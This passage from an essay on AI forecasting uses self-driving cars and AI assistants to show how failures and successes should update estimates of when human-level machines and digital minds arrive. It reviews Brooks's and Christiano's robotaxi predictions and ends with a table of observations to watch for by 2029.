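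An optimist who claims that a system has an ability it failed to show should say what is blocking the ability and what change would remove the block, and someone should then try that change. Lampinen did this by adding examples to the prompt, and the models improved. Without such a test, the hidden ability is only a guess, and the forecaster should still treat the failure as some evidence that the ability is missing.

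### Counting the same evidence twice

The forecaster has lowered her estimate from 30% to 21% because of the shortcomings of self-driving cars. She might then assign the same likelihood ratio, 0.63, to the shortcomings of AI assistants and multiply her odds by it again, which would lower her estimate to about 15%.

She would be right only if the two gaps were independent once she had settled whether human-level machines are near. They probably aren't. Car software and assistants both rely heavily on neural networks that learn from large numbers of examples, and both have trouble with situations that their examples cover poorly. If that one weakness causes both gaps, then anyone who knows about the cars should already expect the assistants to have problems. The correct calculation is

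P(both gaps) = P(gap in cars) × P(gap in assistants, given the gap in cars)

with each probability worked out once on the assumption that human-level machines are near and once on the assumption that they aren't. Suppose that, knowing about the cars, she thinks the assistants' gap was 85% probable if human-level machines are near and 97% probable if they aren't. The second ratio is then 0.88, and her forecast falls from 21% to 19%, not to 15%.

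A long list of disappointments can lead to the same mistake. Besides the slow deployment of self-driving cars, *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of AGI by 2047 or 2116* mentions a study in which AI coding assistants made programmers 19% less productive, businesses that report no financial benefit from AI, and companies that have given up trying to use it. Unreliable models could cause all three. If so, together they would provide little more evidence than the unreliability alone.

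A forecaster can also double count by starting from an estimate that already reflects self-driving cars. The 30% in the worked example was supposed to be her estimate before she considered them, but almost everyone who forecasts AI has seen ten years of news about robotaxis. If that news already influenced her 30%, she shouldn't adjust for it again. The same applies to both of the real forecasts above, since Christiano, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had all thought about self-driving before they chose their numbers.

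Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 0.4% by multiplying ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded:

| What has to happen by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms good enough for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
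| Far greater production of chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90% and 95% |

They cited the difficulty of driving to support their doubts about algorithms, because even this much easier problem was taking a long time to solve. They also cited it to support their doubts about fast learning, because cars were learning to drive more slowly than teenagers do, despite billions of dollars of investment.

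One reader of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* objected that the paper gave too many explanations for the slow progress of self-driving cars. Inadequate algorithms would be enough to explain it, and so would the paper's view that a human-level algorithm needs far more computing power than a car has. If either explanation is right, the slow progress isn't separate evidence that good algorithms would learn slowly. Another reader thought that better algorithms, faster learning, lower running costs and better robots looked like parts of a single trend, so if one goes well, the others probably will too.

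The reply was that the factors are "massively correlated", but that the estimates already account for this because each is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Without that condition, for example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would have put the chance of enough chips and power much lower than 46%.

That is a fair answer to the complaint that they multiplied as if the steps were independent, but it doesn't fully answer the objection about driving. When they estimate how fast AGIs will learn, they are supposed to assume that somebody has found algorithms good enough for AGI. The cars of 2023 didn't have such algorithms, so their slow learning is weak evidence about a world that does. At 60% and 40%, the first two steps have a 24% chance of both succeeding. If algorithms good enough for AGI would very likely learn quickly, the 40% might become 90%, which would raise the chance to 54%.

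### From behaviour to minds

People who doubt that human-level machines are near sometimes conclude that conscious machines must be far off as well. The same forecaster can work out how much her lower estimate should affect the chance of a machine mind by 2036:

P(mind) = P(mind | human-level) × P(human-level) + P(mind | not) × P(not)

Here "human-level" means that a machine with the full range of human-level behaviour exists by 2036, and "not" means that none does. Suppose, again for illustration, that she gives machine minds a 50% chance in the first case and a 5% chance in the second.

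before: 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 18.5%

after: 0.5 × 0.213 + 0.05 × 0.787 ≈ 14.6%

Her forecast for human-level behaviour fell by almost nine points, but her forecast for minds fell by only about four. She puts the chance of machine minds at 50% if machines reach human-level behaviour and 5% if they don't, so each point off the first forecast takes 0.45 of a point off the second. If she thought behaviour made no difference to whether a machine has a mind, those two chances would be equal and the failures of cars wouldn't change her second forecast.

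Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025 about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked only about those that could be helped or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that one would exist by 2030, 40% by 2040 and 65% by 2100.

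These figures are probably too high because, as Caviola and Saad warn, people who take the idea seriously were more likely to be in the sample. The median estimate for 2040 was 50% among AI researchers and policy experts, but 15% among the seven professional forecasters. Seven people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is still relevant to anyone making their own forecast.

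Respondents also estimated how likely it was that digital minds would come before AGI, which the survey defined as a system that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. Although 89% thought that order unlikely, the median estimate was 27.5%. That number can't simply replace the 5% in the example, since it has no deadline and isn't conditional on AGI failing to arrive. But it suggests that many of these respondents would find 5% too low. With 15% instead, the forecast for minds would start at 25.5% and fall to 22.5%, a drop of only three points.

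One reason respondents gave was that an AGI needs a robot body for some valuable work, while a digital mind probably doesn't need a body. If that is right, a machine's failure to drive or load a dishwasher is evidence against AGI arriving soon, but hardly any evidence against a digital mind doing so. Others expected AGI first because valuable work doesn't require experience, or because an AGI would make it much easier to build a digital mind. On that last view, the failures of today's products also suggest that digital minds will arrive later, but only because they suggest a later arrival for the AGI that would help build them.

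Someone could also use today's failures to argue against machine consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) considers the argument that current algorithms lack something essential for general intelligence or understanding. To extend this into an argument against digital consciousness, a sceptic has to add that every other digital approach will have similar limits. Even then, the paper classes the result as a practical challenge that makes digital consciousness improbable, not as a proof that it is impossible. A researcher who thinks a different kind of program could supply what current algorithms lack can accept every complaint about today's cars and assistants without becoming more doubtful about conscious machines.

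## What progress in cars and assistants would show

If a shortcoming in today's assistants or self-driving cars lowers the estimated probability that human-level machines will arrive soon, fixing it must raise that estimate. A forecaster who expected to lower the estimate whether or not the products improved could have started with the lower one, without waiting for the evidence.

The forecaster in the worked example went from 30% to 21% because she thought the gap in driving was 60% likely if human-level machines will arrive by 2036 and 95% likely if they won't. The same numbers fix what she should have concluded if a car that drives everywhere had appeared by the end of 2026. That had a 40% chance in the first case and a 5% chance in the second:

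likelihood ratio = 0.40 ÷ 0.05 = 8

odds afterwards ≈ 0.43 × 8 ≈ 3.4

probability afterwards ≈ 3.4 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 77%

Success would have moved her by 47 points, while failure moved her by only nine, because she expected failure. Weighted by how likely she thought each outcome was, the two results average out to her starting point:

0.845 × 21.3% + 0.155 × 77.4% ≈ 30%

She may feel that 77% is far too high a forecast to base on a good car. In that case her 5% was too low, because engineers might well have solved driving without being close to a general machine. Raising it to 20% cuts the ratio for success from 8 to 2, so success would have raised her forecast only to 46%. The gap also becomes weaker evidence, since it is now 80% likely, rather than 95%, if human-level machines are far off. Her forecast therefore falls to 24% instead of 21%.

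A sceptic who would dismiss a car that drives everywhere as clever narrow engineering can't also treat its absence as strong evidence against human-level machines arriving soon. The exception is a task that almost everyone expects machines to manage. If an assistant is 99% likely to handle calendar invitations by 2030 when human-level machines are near and 90% likely when they aren't, success is weak evidence that they are near (a likelihood ratio of 1.1), but failure is strong evidence that they aren't (a ratio of 0.1). Sceptics can't use this exception for driving, because they didn't expect cars to drive everywhere by 2026.

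The Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) suggested that sceptics may have felt "initially confounded" by driverless taxis in San Francisco and "ultimately validated" when the authorities ordered them off the streets. It is reasonable to have both reactions, and a sceptic who kept only the second would be ignoring the evidence behind the first.

The gap didn't close in 2026, so the forecaster needs new estimates for later years. Suppose she thinks the gap has a 30% chance of closing by the end of 2029 if human-level machines will arrive by 2036, and a 10% chance if they won't. The ratio for success is now 3, because engineers will have had three more years to close the gap by narrower methods. Success would raise her probability of human-level machines by 2036 from 21% to 45%, and another three years of failure would lower it to 17%.

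### How the gap closes

Maps, narrow operating limits and remote staff can all make a taxi service work without making its software more general. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) credits the company's expansion to a "generalizable Driver" and an "operational playbook". The forecaster wants to know how much each contributed to the expansion.

Waymo still relies partly on a set procedure for entering each new city. Its move into Germany begins with mapping a city's streets and testing with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026). In Tampa, the company began mapping and testing in late 2025, according to WUSF's *Waymo robotaxis coming to Orlando. Tampa is on list for future expansion* (2026), and Compton reports that it gradually opened rides to the public there from the following September. Some of those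 months probably went on depots, permits and training for the fire service.

The time a company spends preparing for each city is therefore worth tracking. If it shrinks from months to days, the software is doing more of the work. Delays can have other causes, though. Waymo had hoped to open in London by September 2026 and now expects to in 2027, but Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* attributes this to a missing permit and missing guidelines from the city's transport authority, so the delay is weak evidence about how the cars would drive there.

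Much stronger evidence would come from a single system that drove in a new country without local preparation. It would face unfamiliar signs and different driving habits, perhaps on the other side of the road, with no detailed map and nobody to call for help. Few narrow methods could manage that. Someone would still have to check the training data, because a model trained on dashcam videos from every country would have had some local preparation.

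In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that restricting what language models can do improves them, but that more training doesn't necessarily do so. When he first used ChatGPT for programming, it invented plausible names for Apple library functions that didn't exist. He has since seen "real progress" in coding assistants, but calls programming a narrow use. If an assistant gets better because engineers wrote checks for one kind of job, the improvement won't extend to other kinds. A forecaster can test whether the checks explain the improvement by giving the assistant a different kind of job without them.

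Expected progress is also weak evidence, however it comes about. In January 2026, Brooks already thought Waymo had a good chance of doubling from five cities to ten that year, so reaching ten should hardly have changed his mind. In December, UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reported that Waymo had reached 15 markets, which should have changed his mind a little.

### What perfect driving would leave open

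The lower-bound argument doesn't work in reverse, so solving driving wouldn't show that human-level machines are close. A machine that can drive may lack every other human ability, and human-level machines could still arrive no sooner than machines that can do plumbing, nursing and other human tasks.

The forecaster can use this to test her 77%. A machine with the full range of human abilities could help a frail person out of bed and into the bath, so anyone who gives that machine a 77% chance by 2036 must give a robot carer at least the same chance. Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says nobody has yet shown a robot reliably doing even one of these jobs. If an excellent car wouldn't make her 77% confident of a robot carer, she has another reason to raise the 5%.

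Driving perfectly is only part of a taxi driver's job. A Waymo can't shut a door that a passenger leaves open. Brooks describes an app called Honk through which Waymo pays people around $20 for small jobs such as closing the door. A human driver does these jobs too, though no one counts them as driving. Treating the car as most of the way to a human-level machine would repeat the first-step fallacy.

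### Brooks's predictions

Brooks (2018), in *My Dated Predictions*, argued that people tend to underestimate how long a new technology takes to spread after the first demonstrations. He dated dozens of events, most of them "no earlier than" a given year, and promised to review the predictions every January until 2050. Five concern driverless taxis. One of these, service on every street in Cambridgeport, Massachusetts, and Greenwich Village, New York, is dated no earlier than 2035. The table scores the other four on the assumption that a service with remote human help counts as driverless.

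| Prediction | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A service in one major US city, with fixed pick-up points and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | San Francisco had one by 2023, so the prediction holds |
| Such services in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached 10 metropolitan areas in 2026, so it holds |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in 15 markets in December 2026, so it will very probably hold |
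| A service in one major US city with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points | 2032 | San Francisco had something close to it by the start of 2025 |

Brooks doesn't count most of this as driverless. He says the industry promised cars that would drive themselves, but Waymo has three groups of people helping its cars: customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who give the cars commands, and the Honk workers. He reports that in November 2025 a Waymo on his street tried to squeeze past a delivery truck with a long load sticking out of the back. Brooks walked at the car to force it back, and it tried twice more before turning round. He infers that a remote worker eventually told it to turn round, though he couldn't see that happen.

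In mid-2026 he relaxed his rule for the 50-city prediction to count services in which a remote person can intervene, but not those with a safety driver in a front seat. Even so, he declared the prediction correct 18 months early, because for it to fail Waymo would have to expand from about ten cities to 50 during 2027. Relaxing the rule made the prediction easier to prove wrong, which is to his credit, but the risk of that happening was still small.

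He didn't relax the rule for the last row of the table, where it matters far more. In January 2025 he acknowledged that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this" eight years earlier than he had predicted, but objected that people were still involved. If he allowed remote help for one city, as he now does for 50, his 2032 prediction would probably be wrong. His other objection is better because it comes from the original wording, which requires arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

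A "no earlier than" forecast is also hard to get wrong, because it counts as correct even if the event comes decades after the date or never. Brooks now considers his dates for people on Mars wildly optimistic, but he still expects to mark them as "not wrong". His record is good evidence that the optimists' dates were too early, but weaker evidence that his own were about right.

The optimists did much worse. Brooks keeps a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. The dates for 18 of them have passed, and by his count none has come true.

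### Christiano's ten cities

Christiano's bets were easier to lose. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen similar bets. In April 2016 he put the chance of reaching ten cities by then at 60%. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, and in July 2023 he conceded that he had lost.

Even then, people disagreed about how many cities counted. One reader pointed out that Cruise was operating in several, and others replied that its San Francisco service had a long waiting list and, for many users, covered only half the city and ran only at night. Christiano said the first deployment that might have met his standard was in Phoenix in 2022.

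Looking back, he thought a sensible forecast in 2016 would have been 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as his 60%. His forecast implied a 40% chance of failure and a 10% forecast implied a 90% chance, so the failure favoured the lower forecast by a ratio of 2.25. The dozen bets he lost don't multiply this ratio, because they all depended on more or less the same event.

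When readers asked for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest US cities to have self-driving cars that the public could hail. He changed the number from two years within a minute of posting it, and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable his forecasts were.

He was late by one month or nine, depending on which services count. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) announced its tenth metropolitan area in February, but passengers in the four newest needed an invitation. Anyone could already hail a car in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, though in Austin and Atlanta only through Uber, which may send a human driver instead. Miami and Orlando opened to everyone in April, according to Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026). Waymo's *From the road* (2026), a series of short posts, records that Nashville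 did so in June. Dallas followed in early August.

| Rule for counting a city | When Waymo appears to have reached ten |
|---|---|
| Some members of the public can ride, even if only by invitation | 24 February 2026 |
| Anyone can hail a car | 20 August 2026, when Waymo opened Houston to everyone |
| Anyone can hail a car, and the city is among the 50 largest, which excludes Orlando | 14 October 2026, when Waymo opened San Antonio and San Diego to everyone |

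Under any of these rules, the original bets lost by roughly three years, and the 2023 median was less than a year too early. Christiano also gave a median of three and a half years for a stricter version, which requires the cars to be able to handle more than half of the commutes in each city. That version depends on the weather and on where people live and work, and would be much harder to settle.

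### Whether the sceptics moved the goalposts

Optimists commonly object to scorekeeping like Brooks's because, they say, people stop counting an achievement as intelligence once a machine has managed it. Researchers call this the *AI effect*. In *Machines Who Think* (2004), the historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox", in which practical successes become part of other fields and AI researchers are left with only the unsolved problems. A popular version defines AI as "whatever hasn't been done yet". After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics said it had won by brute force and didn't really understand chess. Brooks himself said in 2002 that once people understand a system, they tend to call it just computation.

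The sceptics' defence is that the companies delivered a different product from the one they had promised. A fair test of this defence is whether the sceptic stated the requirement before the success or after it. Brooks passes at least in part, because *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (Brooks, 2020) defined driverless as having no human driver in the car "or even operating it remotely" years before Waymo's service in San Francisco. But Waymo's remote staff mostly advise the cars and don't operate them, so his definition doesn't clearly exclude what Waymo built.

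The companies have also changed the goal. Brooks recalls that "self-driving car" originally meant a family car that anyone could buy and send anywhere. People now use the phrase for a taxi service in selected cities.

A sceptic can honestly change her mind about what a task requires, as many people did about chess after Deep Blue, but her new view applies to past failures as well as successes. Suppose she said in 2018 that a car would need real understanding to cope with San Francisco, and now says that cars manage with maps, expensive sensors and phone calls. She may be right, but if so, driving there was never a good test of understanding, and the years when cars couldn't do it were no evidence that machines lacked it. The AI effect becomes a fault when she discounts the success but still counts the earlier failures.

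### If human-level machines arrive gradually

In his 2024 essay *Self-driving as a case study for AGI*, Karpathy used cars as a model for how AGI might gradually arrive. If he is right, forecasters who wait for one decisive event will ignore most of the evidence. They would do better to follow measures that change a little every year, such as the number of miles a car drives between requests for help. Brooks considers the rate of human intervention the most important measure for robotaxis because he thinks it will determine whether they make money. In January 2026 he wrote that people believed the cars needed help every few miles. Later figures from California work out to one stop for help about every 200 miles, although they may leave out help given while a car is moving.

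By October 2025, Karpathy was stressing how much remained to be done. When Patel asked why self-driving had taken a decade, he replied that work on it had started in the 1980s, with demonstrations such as a self-driving truck in 1986, and was still far from finished. By self-driving he usually means a system deployed so widely that people no longer need a driving licence. He called the existing services minimal and uneconomical, and said of the human driver that "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them".

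Brooks also said he knew nothing specific about how Waymo works, and he seems to have been too pessimistic about it, because Waymo has far too few remote agents for them to be driving the fleet. His doubts about money look sounder. Investors valued Waymo at $126 billion in early 2026, around 360 times its annual revenue, which Brooks put at about $350 million. That valuation relied on growth that hadn't happened yet. WUSF reports that Waymo's target for the end of 2026 was more than a million paid rides a week. The latest total Waymo had published by December was just over half of that.

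### Six observations and what to settle beforehand

Disputes over remote help and waiting lists would have been much shorter if everyone had agreed on the rules in advance. A forecaster who wants to learn from the next few years should write down the event, the date, the help the machine may have and who will judge the result. She should also record how likely she thinks the event is if human-level machines are near and if they aren't, because both estimates are easy to adjust once she knows what happened.

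Stagnation is evidence against human-level machines arriving soon only if people keep trying to make progress. If investors gave up on robotaxis in 2027, a lack of improvement by 2029 would mostly reflect the lack of funding. But Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026, and if spending on that scale didn't reduce how often cars need remote help by the end of 2029, lack of effort would be a poor explanation.

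Stagnation in assistants would be stronger evidence against human-level machines arriving soon than stagnation in cars, because many people who expect such machines soon expect them to be developed from the models behind today's assistants. Those models have been improving quickly, as their results on the Remote Labor Index show. Three years without improvement would be very surprising if human-level machines were going to arrive by 2036.

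The table starts from 19%, the forecaster's estimate after accounting for both cars and assistants. Each observation is something she might see by the end of 2029. The ratios are illustrative judgments, and she shouldn't multiply them together, because a single improvement in general-purpose models could lead to several of the observations.

| Observation by the end of 2029 | Direction and strength | Forecast for 2036 | What to fix in advance |
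|---|---|---|---|
| **Cars:** one system drives in a new country as safely as local drivers, with no local preparation and no remote help | Up, fairly strong (ratio 3) | 42% | The country, the season, the number of miles, and what the system may have learned from |
| **Cars:** robotaxis with maps and remote staff operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | Up, weak (1.2) | 22% | Whether waiting lists count, how much of each city the service must cover, and how often the cars may ask for help |
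| **Cars:** the rate of remote help and the trouble with roadworks stay the same despite heavy spending | Down, modest (0.7) | 14% | The minimum spending, the roads and weather compared, and how to allow for changes in regulation |
| **Assistants:** one agent does three months of varied office work at unfamiliar firms as well as temps who start on the same day | Up, fairly strong (4) | 49% | Firms and jobs chosen at random after the model's release, equal access to files and colleagues, and the cost of each kind of mistake |
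| **Assistants:** an agent gets a near-perfect score on a public test, using software built for that test | Up, very weak (1.1) | 21% | A second set of secret tasks, standard software, and a score that counts only fully correct work |
| **Assistants:** success on long jobs and on repeated attempts stays flat for three years despite heavy spending | Down, strong (0.4) | 9% | Tests that still leave room to improve, the minimum spending, and the number of attempts at each task |
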